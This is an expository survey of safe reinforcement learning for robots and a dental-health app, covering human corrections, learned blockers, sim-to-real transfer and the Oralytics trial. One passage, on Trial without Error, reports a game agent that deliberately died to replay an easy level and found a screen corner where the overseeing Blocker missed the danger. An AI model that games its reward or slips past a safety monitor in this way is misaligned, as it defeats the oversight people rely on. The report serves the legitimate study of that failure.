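Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on 12 tasks, seven of which are in the table. The last column gives the success rate of policies trained only to imitate people.

| Task | Decisions | Training time | HIL-SERL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive | 21,000 | 1 hour | 100% | 79% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 25,000 | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |
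| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 10,000 | 1¼ hours | 100% | 8% |
| Insert a memory card | 32,000 | 1½ hours | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 36,000 | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 50,000 | 2½ hours | 100% | 26% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 108,000 | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |

The other five tasks also reached 100%, in one to two and a half hours each. The training times include resets and pauses. The 10,000 decisions in the Jenga task span about 500 two-second attempts, so the arm was moving for about 17 of the 75 minutes of training.

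For most tasks, the imitation policies had as many episodes and roughly as many corrections as HIL-SERL, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning from a reward. The exceptions were Jenga and the pan, for which the imitation policies had only demonstrations (50 and 200, respectively). Imitation policies reproduce people's hesitation, whereas HIL-SERL gives more weight to earlier rewards, which favors faster ways to finish a task. HIL-SERL took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

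Each success rate comes from 100 tests, which is too few to rule out a true failure rate of 3%. At that rate, a factory that inserts 1,000 cards a day would have about 30 failures a day. The test conditions were also narrow, with starting positions that varied by a few centimetres at most, and in some tasks not at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test the policies in cluttered or changing surroundings, although some recovered when a person moved the motherboard or forced the gripper open.

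Corrections became rarer and shorter as training went on, and the share of time steps under human control, averaged over 20 episodes, fell to 0% by the end. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL failed completely on all three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% on the pan task, 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. Corrections therefore mattered most for precise tasks with continuous contact.

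The paper does not count unsafe events. Its main evidence of safety is that the computer started after the robot assembled it, and the researchers say training did not damage the computer's delicate parts. The intervention rate can't replace a count, because an operator may take over to prevent damage or to save time.

### Results from other laboratories

Two papers from 2026 reran HIL-SERL for comparison, with very different results. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a single arm with 20 demonstrations per task and random starting positions, and it failed almost completely. HIL-SERL succeeded in 17% of tests at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 7% at fitting a gear, 2% at unscrewing a bottle cap, and none at inserting a plug or routing a cable.

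In its developers' own tests, ReF-HIL reached 90% success on all five tasks within 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at between 92 and 100%. HIL-SERL stores a human correction as additional experience but doesn't treat it as a sign that the preceding actions were bad. ReF-HIL does, lowering the estimated value of up to ten actions just before each correction. It also uses successful human runs to estimate how good each situation is, and penalises the agent's own estimate if it is lower. The policy may search freely among actions similar to human ones, but training pulls it back if it goes further. Without the human value estimates, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47%. The limit on actions improved results on four tasks but made them slightly worse on the gear task.

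The published margins of error cover repeated tests of the same policies, not repeated training. Bad luck in training could explain one low figure for HIL-SERL, but is unlikely to explain all five. More likely, the tasks, random starting positions or settings suited it badly. The second comparison supports this. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) started the objects and arm in the same place every time, and HIL-SERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on six tasks in 6 to 70 minutes.

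### One demonstration and a set of geometric rules

Liu, Yu and colleagues designed AutoSERL to keep the benefit of corrections without the operator. The system compares the arm's position with the path of a single demonstration and intervenes according to three rules.

The first rule keeps the arm near the demonstrated path. AutoSERL compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstration that moves forward with time. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, a motion planner steers it to within 5 mm of that point. For example, if the demonstration lowers a plug straight down and the arm has drifted 3 cm to the left, the planner moves it back to the right. The planner doesn't make a correction that would move the arm backward along the path. Since the person kept clear of obstacles during the demonstration, staying near the path usually avoids them too.

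The second rule frees an arm that is stuck against the target. If the point on the path nearest the arm has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps, the arm returns to a safe point and replays a recorded part of the demonstration. The third rule switches off all help once the arm succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

The rules depend on one another. With the first rule but not the second, the arm learned worse than with no interventions, probably because the planner sometimes led it into positions it could not escape. With no rule for stopping, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

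| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Insert a power plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

These are the times taken to reach 50 successes in 50 tests. After learning from a 99-step demonstration, the agent inserted the power plug in 54 steps, so it did more than copy. However, a person labelled each success, and the paper reports no count of collisions or other unsafe events. The rules apply to tasks in which the arm brings one held object to one target. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path can't show how to recover when a task can go wrong in many ways.

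One demonstration is enough here partly because the rules never treat it as the boundary of what is safe. By contrast, the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) learned its safe set from demonstrations and kept updating it in simulated navigation tasks. With fewer than 125 demonstrations on one task, it often missed the goal, became more pessimistic after each failure, and finally stayed at its starting point. When the researchers deleted recent failed episodes from its memory, 25 demonstrations were enough.

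### Safer movements from a rough simulator

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses no demonstrations. Its robot has two arms on a wheeled base, so random commands to all its joints would be dangerous and uninformative. SLAC first learns a smaller set of useful movements in a crude simulator, which takes less than 20 minutes to build for each scene. The simulator has a whiteboard the robot can touch and objects it can hit, but no ink to wipe off and no reward for wiping.

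In this first stage, the agent learns a *decoder* that turns a short code into a sequence of joint commands. Each part Zᵢ of the code should control one thing Sᵢ, such as the position of the base or contact with the board, and affect everything else as little as possible. Training therefore maximises the sum over all parts of

**I(Zᵢ; Sᵢ) − λ·I(Zᵢ; everything except Sᵢ)**

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The weight λ is small, for example 0.1, because some things can't move independently. A separate safety term penalises large or abrupt commands, collisions and excessive force.

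In the second stage, the real robot learns from its camera which codes to choose. Each code lasts for several steps, so the robot has fewer decisions to learn. It also works out which parts of the code affect which parts of the reward, so a reward for looking at the table, for instance, doesn't change how the robot moves its base.

Hu and colleagues tested four tasks, including wiping a whiteboard next to an obstacle and sweeping rubbish into a bag the robot was holding. Each task had 50 minutes of live practice.

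| Method | Successes in 40 tests | Unsafe events in 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the robot (SERL) | 0 | 45 |
| Training in simulation, then continuing on the robot (RLPD) | 9 | 130 |

A fourth method, which trained entirely in simulation, succeeded in 8 tests. Both it and RLPD needed a simulator that included the task itself, and neither could have done well with a poor one. SLAC succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 trials on each task, and with so few trials, its success rates are much less precise than those of HIL-SERL. Its five unsafe events, four of them in the task with the obstacle, are a large improvement on the alternatives but still amount to one every 40 minutes. The decoder makes unsafe movements less likely but does not rule them out.

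| System | Live training | Final success | What people supply | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours | 100% | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections | Not counted |
| ReF-HIL | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% | 92 to 100% | 20 demonstrations, corrections | Not counted |
| AutoSERL | 8 to 45 minutes | 100% | One demonstration, success labels | Not counted |
| SLAC | 50 minutes | 70 to 90% | A rough simulator, a reward | 5 in four runs |

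The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by learning time. Only SLAC reports a number that an operator could use to estimate how much harm to expect.

### What it costs to have someone watching

An operator who watched every HIL-SERL run from start to finish would have spent about 24 hours on the 12 tasks, or two hours each. A factory that repeats one task for months can easily spare two hours. At the same rate, a household robot with a hundred tasks would need 200 hours of supervision, and more if the kitchen changed.

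The stakes were also low, since a missed correction might ruin a memory card. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied the harder case, in which not even one mistake is acceptable. A human overseer saw each action before the agent carried it out. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learned from these decisions, then took over from the overseer permanently.

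The researchers tested this on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all three at the last moment, and so did not have to be good at the game. After about four and a half hours of human oversight, the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

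In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, a robot making ten decisions a second would have a catastrophe about every 17 minutes.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed worse. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat the easy first level and score more points there. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying on purpose, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger, until its pursuer killed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and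 the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Training with large penalties but no Blocker did not work either, because the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate after the overseer left. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Once the agent stopped making a mistake, it no longer saw examples of it and eventually tried it again. The rate of attempts reached zero only when the researchers switched off both learning and randomness.

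### The labour formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

**total time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

The last factor is how many attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, 120 were enough because the rule was simple.

| Agent | Time per observation | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Total time |
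|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to Pong, so catastrophes are common | 0.8 seconds | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Already careful, so catastrophes are rare | 0.8 seconds | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |

The 111 days are continuous, so learning this simple rule would take 333 eight-hour working days. According to the formula, the Blocker takes longer to train when the agent is more careful. Demonstrations would also lengthen its training, since they help the agent avoid mistakes from the start.

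Saunders and colleagues extended the estimate to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which walking off a ledge is fatal. An agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges, and they estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more. At the Pong speed of 0.8 seconds per frame, the oversight would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments.

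More efficient learners have since weakened part of this argument. HIL-SERL needed tens of thousands of decisions rather than 100 million, but it never trained a Blocker, and its operators did not have to recognise every dangerous action in advance. The formula still applies to anyone who wants a machine to replace the overseer and make almost no errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, for instance in simulation, to collect examples faster. They also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation.

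Some tasks are also too fast to supervise, because a person needs at least a tenth of a second to react. Luo, Xu and colleagues used no human corrections when they trained a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, and relied on 30 demonstrations instead.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

If the agent can decide when to call for help, the person can do something else until it does. But the agent has to ask before it makes a mistake it can't undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". It resembles the unlabelled heating switch, except that one choice leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

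Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, or by judging the agent only on the situations it reaches. By the second standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly. Safe algorithms for CMDPs usually start from a known safe policy instead, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that two of them also need periodic resets and observable costs.

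Plaut and colleagues replace these with a *mentor*. At any step the agent may ask, and the mentor shows what they would do in the present state. The agent must also be able to apply an answer to similar states, with less confidence the more the states differ. In outline, the algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. Regret here is the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the reward the agent earned. Over T steps, they prove that

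**regret ÷ T → 0  and  number of requests ÷ T → 0**

as T grows. If requests grew with the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The share of steps with a request would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The proof covers systems with infinitely many states and no resets. The 2024 paper had dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, and the newer result adds the promise of high reward.

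The theorem guarantees only slow improvement, which is a serious limitation. The regret bound grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. For the bound on average regret per step to fall by a factor of ten, T has to grow by a factor of 10²ⁿ⁺², which is 10,000 with one dimension and 10¹⁶ with seven, the number in the race car's basic state. As with the earlier worst-case bounds, a real system may be much easier, but the theorem is no reason to expect an arm to become independent within hours.

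The other assumptions are also demanding. Someone has to define similarity so that similar states call for similar actions. This is hard with camera images, where a plug 2 mm out of line looks almost the same as one that fits. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help, before it acts. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that copies a mentor's fatal error has zero regret. HIL-SERL offers no such guarantee, but training with a reward let its robots work faster than training them to imitate their teachers did. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can also surpass its mentor. The result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, and it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses about the world.

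### Learning from an episode that someone else rescued

Interventions also complicate learning. Suppose a walking robot starts to fall at step 40 of an episode, a recovery controller steadies it for 20 steps, and the robot then walks on. PPO and similar algorithms are designed to learn from actions chosen by the policy they are improving, so treating the 20 recovery actions as the policy's own biases the update. The usual correction compares how likely the policy and the recovery controller were to choose each action, but it fails when the recovery controller is deterministic, because its actions then have no probability density.

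Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that the correct update is simpler. Let M be the set of states in which the policy acts for itself, θ the policy's adjustable parameters, and R the total reward of the episode. The direction in which to change θ is then the average over episodes of

**R × (sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps with sₜ in M)**

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. In the example, the update leaves out the 20 rescue actions but keeps their effect on R. The recovery controller drops out of the formula because changing θ doesn't change what it does.

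SafeExplorer adds this update to PPO, along with a rule for imitating the recovery controller only after successful rescues. In three simulated walking tasks, with ten runs each, it had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than standard PPO, and its final reward was at least as high. On the task with 43 times fewer falls, 8.7% of the rescues ended in a fall, yet every run reached the target performance. Most of the protection comes from having a recovery controller, which standard PPO lacked. Daneshmand and colleagues used a normal amount of data for simulation and don't claim that the method makes learning from scratch practical on a real robot.

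The update optimises the policy and the recovery controller as a pair, so the controller must stay in place after training. The theorem also requires that the controller step in based only on the state, and that its behaviour not depend on the policy's parameters. A fixed rule about the robot's tilt meets both conditions. A human operator may not, because someone who has watched an arm succeed 50 times will probably wait longer before taking over. HIL-SERL doesn't depend on this theorem, since its off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that the policy did not choose.

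## Robots trained in simulation and then left unchanged

An agent that never practises on the real machine needs nobody to rescue it. Developers of walking robots often train a policy in a simulator, copy it to the robot, and leave it unchanged. If the policy works without tuning on the robot, they call this *zero-shot transfer*.

### Years of practice in a few hours

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the company's own account of how it taught its humanoid robots to walk. Figure simulated thousands of robots in parallel and collected years of experience in a few hours. Even at real-time speed, 4,000 simulated robots would gather 2.3 years of practice in five hours, and their falls would not damage any hardware.

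A policy that has practised on only one simulated robot may depend on details that the simulator has wrong. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes the problem as a mismatch between two functions:

**next state in simulation = f_sim(state, action, e)**

**next state in reality = f_real(state, action)**

*Domain randomisation* gives each simulated robot different settings e, such as mass. If engineers believe that a robot weighs 30 kg but it really weighs 32 kg, a policy trained on simulated robots weighing 27 to 33 kg will have been trained on something close to the real one. Randomisation helps much less with effects that f_sim leaves out. If the simulated legs are rigid and the real ones bend, no choice of e reproduces the real robot.

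In simulation, Figure varied the terrain and the motors' behaviour, and exposed the robots to trips, slips and shoves. On the real robots, a fast feedback loop also corrects the motors' force about a thousand times a second. The company reports that ten robots walked with the same neural network and no individual adjustments.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids even faster, in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They randomised mass, friction and the delay before an action takes effect, and pushed the simulated robots every five to ten seconds.

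A policy with fixed weights can still adjust to its conditions if it receives a history of sensor readings. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) explain one method, in which a teacher policy first learns with access to almost everything in the simulator, including the terrain and outside disturbances. A student policy then learns to match the teacher using only recent measurements that the real robot can make, such as joint angles. If a foot slides further than usual, the student can change its gait without a friction measurement or any weight updates.

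### A four-legged robot in the forest

*Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed example. A computer first calculated 180,000 short movements, totalling 15.5 hours of motion, and the motor forces for each, using a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body moving in two dimensions. This calculation took eight minutes, not including the two training stages that followed. A neural network learned these basic movements, and then reinforcement learning in a fuller simulator taught the robot when to use them on stairs, gaps and high steps.

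Finally, a student network learned to estimate the shape of the ground from a depth camera and a laser scanner, because the real robot has no exact map. The robot, HOUND, completed a 1.1 km route across a campus and 0.34 km of forest with fallen trees, exposed roots and slippery leaves. It chose between trotting and bounding on its own. It briefly reached 6 metres per second just before landing from a jump down three steps, so the drop may have added to its speed.

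The two routes show that a policy trained in simulation can handle rough natural ground, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fall. For the transfer, Kang and colleagues also had to fit custom vibration absorbers to keep the sensors steady during impacts.

### Where the cost goes

These robots need almost no live interaction for training, so they are extremely data-efficient by the usual measures, but those measures leave out the work on the simulator. Seo and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find where the simulator was wrong, correct the simulator and train again. If a team needed ten cycles, each with a day of testing and repairs, the 15-minute training runs would total only two and a half hours, so faster training would hardly shorten the project.

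The thesis *From Simulation to Reality* reports transfers to six robot platforms within weeks. One good simulator can serve every robot of the same model, so a manufacturer can spread the simulator's cost over thousands of machines. Buildings differ, so each may need its own simulator.

The danger shifts from training to the first live runs. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". A policy can also disappoint even when its simulator has passed a reasonable check, as happened with the Darmstadt heating network.

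Any weakness that survives the transfer remains, and cumulative regret keeps growing, because the policy no longer learns.

### How SPiDR allows for the simulator's errors

Randomisation alone can't guarantee that a robot stays within its cost budget, because it limits only the average cost across the simulated robots, and the real cost can be higher. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example in which one state brings both reward and cost. For illustration, the budget might allow the agent to enter this state 55% of the time.

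| Action | Chance of entering the state in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 60% |
| Second | 50% | 55% |

The agent chooses the first action because it earns more and meets the budget in every simulator. On the real system, that action exceeds the budget. Each simulator is wrong by only five percentage points, but they are all wrong in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't help.

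SPiDR makes the agent more cautious by raising the cost during training:

**training cost = c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a)**

At each step, several simulators with different physics predict the next state from the same state s and action a. The disagreement v is the variance of their predictions, summed over all the numbers in the state. Suppose three simulators predict that a car will leave a gentle bend at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second, and a sharp bend at 1, 2 and 3. Both sets of predictions average 2, but the variance is 100 times as large for the sharp bend. The agent learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on uncertain physics.

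SOOPER penalised uncertainty in a similar way, but it learned its models from data. SPiDR needs only the engineers' simulator, and any standard algorithm for CMDPs can do the training. As and colleagues prove that the policy will meet the budget in reality if the penalty at every state and action is at least

**γ·L/(1 − γ) × (largest distance between a simulator's prediction and reality)**

where L limits how quickly the expected future cost changes from one state to a neighbouring one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors in the simulator require a substantial penalty.

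Nobody knows L or the distance before the robot runs, so SPiDR uses the disagreement as a substitute. A second theorem supports this if reality is close to the range of simulated physics, but its bound contains an error term that consulting more simulators does not remove. Models that share a mistake may still agree, as on the race car. The guarantee also requires that some policy can meet the budget with the penalty included. If none can, As and colleagues say that engineers must improve the simulator or let the agent learn safely online.

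The SPiDR experiments used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for the energy of its collisions and for leaving the arena. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Each Go1 policy took about an hour to train on one graphics processor.

SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. On the car, they also earned less reward because they drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

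Simpler remedies didn't work for the car. In a simulated test, varying the throttle setting over a range four times as wide still led to violations. Training with a budget of zero, which the learning algorithm failed to meet, also led to violations on the real car. A uniformly tighter budget also requires extra caution where the simulator is accurate.

The hardware evidence is encouraging but limited. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1, and the Go1 policies were trained on flat ground with commands of at most 0.45 metres per second. SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method for coping with uncertain physics, completed 12% of its Go1 trials, but it was trained on only one version of the simulated robot.

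Choosing λ also takes some live data. As and colleagues recommend starting with a high value, then lowering it on the real robot until the cost is close to the budget. The first policy should be safe and perhaps slow, and later ones can be faster. But engineers must know enough about the simulator's errors to set the first λ high enough. SafeOpt's users had the same difficulty choosing its smoothness constant.

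### Does a robot have to go on learning?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding. Vedder expects robot models to imitate large collections of human demonstrations and then improve in conventional simulators based on real situations. Imitation alone would leave them unreliable, and people can't correct a robot by hand for every new task. Vedder cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the imitation stage works. The model learned partly from recordings of human activity and remotely operated robots, and it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

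The first stage still lacks data. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that robotics has no equivalent of the internet's text. Recording demonstrations by remote control requires a robot and a person, and only part of the recording is useful. Vedder agrees that data are scarce. The second stage is also harder for robots than for language models, because a language model can do mathematics and coding exercises entirely on a computer, while a robot trained in a simulator must eventually work in the physical world.

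Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should instead keep learning from their own experience throughout their lives. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, whereas a learning agent could find a way around a broken part. They also observe that earlier agents mastered closed problems with precise rewards but did not go on to master open-ended problems in the real world. HOUND doesn't refute this, because although it moved from simulated to real physics, its designers had already decided what counted as good walking.

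According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents of this kind, and the two call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Silver and Sutton's essay has no example of a robot that learns this way. One of its main examples, AlphaProof, generated a hundred million proofs by interacting with a proof checker at a computer's speed. A chiller plant would need 950 years to make that many decisions. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene.

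Live training wears out robots, and *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) notes that simulation avoids having to maintain thousands of machines that deteriorate at different rates. Robots still wear once they are at work, as their joints loosen and their motors weaken, which is an argument for letting them keep learning. But randomised training can prepare a robot for gradual changes like these. If the changes go beyond the range it trained on, engineers can measure the worn robot, correct the simulator and train a new policy. Slow wear therefore doesn't by itself require the robot to learn on the job.

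When a robot's motor fails on a forest trail, there is no time for this, and Silver and Sutton's case is stronger. But safe live learning is also weakest then. For example, the models behind SOOPER's guarantee may all assume a working motor.

Changes in the surroundings matter less if the designers foresaw them. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier robot, ANYmal, could run its obstacle courses only where the obstacles matched those in its training. HOUND coped with more variety, and designers can keep adding situations to a simulator, but they can't add preferences that nobody has expressed. For example, no simulation of the Indiana house's physics would have predicted that its occupants would feel cold at a temperature they had asked for.

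The case for live learning is strongest where nobody can build a good simulator. The two chiller plants had none, and the simulators built from hotel records often predicted the opposite of a valve's real effect. Better methods of turning records into simulators may change this, as Vedder expects. For now, controllers for such plants have to learn from live data, even though the plants supply it slowly.

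Engineers can also combine training in simulation with learning in the real world, as they did with SLAC's robot and SOOPER's race car. Similarly, As and colleagues suggest adding safe online exploration to simulation-trained policies. But the simulator has to get at least the basic effects of an action right. This is especially difficult when the action is a message to a person, because the person's response doesn't follow from known equations.

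## A dental-health app and a code editor that learn from users

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people to brush their teeth, and Cursor is a code editor that suggests changes to a programmer's code. Both learn from how people respond, which is hard to simulate, but Cursor receives far more data. The Oralytics algorithm made about 11,000 decisions in a ten-month trial, while Cursor's code-completion model handles that many requests in under three seconds.

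### Two decisions a day

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first main Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The trial recruited 79 participants from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on earlier brushing, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

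The reward was

**min(seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, 180) − cost of the prompt**

so someone who brushed for 130 seconds and pressed too hard for 10 of them scored 120 before any cost. A prompt had a cost if the person had recently received many others, and the threshold also depended on how well they were brushing. The cost stands in for a delayed effect, because a prompt today may make someone more likely to ignore the next one.

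A full reinforcement learning method would estimate such delayed effects from data. The design document, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), explains that 140 noisy decisions per person are too few for this. The researchers instead used a *contextual bandit*, which predicts only the immediate reward of each action in the current situation. The inputs to its linear model were the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before.

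### One policy for everyone

Even this simple model could learn little from one person. Participants did not brush at all in almost half of the sessions, and a typical person's score had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Suppose the algorithm sends prompts in half of one person's 140 decisions. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, the data have an 80% chance of revealing an effect only if it is about 30 seconds or more. With the data of 72 participants combined, an effect of 3.5 seconds would be enough. (A software fault had spoiled the data of the other seven.)

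Oralytics therefore *pooled* its data, using everyone's results to update one shared policy each Sunday. With about 25 people in the trial at a time, each week added about 350 decisions, compared with 14 from a single person. People who joined late started with a policy already trained on earlier participants' data. The first participants started with a policy based on a pilot study of nine people, and the researchers expected to use that policy for about five weeks.

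The disadvantage is that a shared policy treats two people in the same recorded situation alike, even if prompts help one and irritate the other. After the trial, Trella and colleagues tested the choice to pool data by simulating each participant and running the trial 500 times with each method. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without it, and they conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference is too consistent to be simulation noise, but 0.3 seconds of brushing has little practical value. Prompts may have changed brushing so little that no policy could have gained much.

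### Why the algorithm kept tossing coins

Oralytics used a form of *Thompson sampling*, which sends a prompt with roughly the probability that, given the data so far, sending it is the better choice. The researchers kept this probability within fixed limits, away from 0 and 1. Early simulations in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. A related trial of an app for reducing cannabis use set them at 0.2 and 0.8, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024).

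Such limits stop an algorithm from locking itself into one policy, as *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) explains for an exercise app. They also help researchers estimate a prompt's effect afterwards, which would be difficult if everyone in a given situation had received the same action. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an algorithm adapts during a trial, standard analyses can give different answers each time the trial is repeated, even with very many participants. To reduce this problem, Oralytics used a smooth formula to adjust the probability in response to new data.

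With limits of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of sending a prompt, an algorithm that had identified the better action would still choose the other one in a fifth of its decisions. But the lower limit prevents the algorithm from avoiding the penalty for prompts by never sending any. With a minimum of 0.1, a participant could expect at least 14 prompts in 70 days.

The system also had fallbacks for failures. Every morning it prepared a 70-day schedule of prompts for each participant. Decisions for the first day used the latest data, and those for the rest of the first two weeks used the last known brushing score. Later decisions were random, with even odds. The phone stored this schedule and followed it until the participant opened the app and downloaded a new one. If the system could not build a schedule from the policy, it made every decision at random with even odds. It left missing or malformed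 new data out of the weekly update.

The trial needed all three fallbacks. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Their phones kept using the stored schedules. A coin toss was an acceptable fallback here because one unnecessary prompt does little harm, but it would be reckless for a chiller plant.

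### Too many prompts or too few

In this trial, "safe" meant that the algorithm should not send so many prompts that people felt burdened and dropped out, or so few that they got no benefit (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). Staff checked the number of prompts every day.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that these checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits. However, staff noticed early in the trial that very few participants had any prompts scheduled on their phones. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but the program that passed on its schedules had not waited long enough to receive them all and had sent some people blank ones.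 Limits on the algorithm's choices could not prevent this, because the fault was in a different program.

### Did the algorithm learn?

Trella and colleagues tracked how the estimated benefit of a prompt changed from week to week in each of 16 situations. An estimate can rise by chance, so they also simulated the trial 500 times for each situation, with prompts having no average effect in that situation, and compared the real estimates with the simulated ones.

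| Situation | What the estimate did | Comparison with simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | Moved in favour of prompts | Probably real learning |
| Morning, good brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | Moved against prompts | Probably real learning |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | Moved in favour of prompts | Probably chance |

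Without the simulations, the third situation would have looked like a success. The first two are reasonable evidence of learning, though one or two of the 16 situations could stand out by chance. The simulator also relied on the assumption that a prompt never makes brushing worse.

But the test cannot show that participants brushed better because the algorithm learned. Everyone had the same learning algorithm, so no group had a fixed policy for comparison. The randomised decisions can still show the immediate effect of a prompt.

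The trial's records later revealed a timing problem that this algorithm could not have learned to correct, because it chose only whether to send a prompt. The delivery time depended on the brushing times that participants had given at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found 1,808 half-day periods in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed, and in 47.6% of them the participant brushed before the prompt arrived. Late prompts also slow learning. If half of all prompts come too late to work, the average effect is halved, and detecting it takes four times as many decisions.

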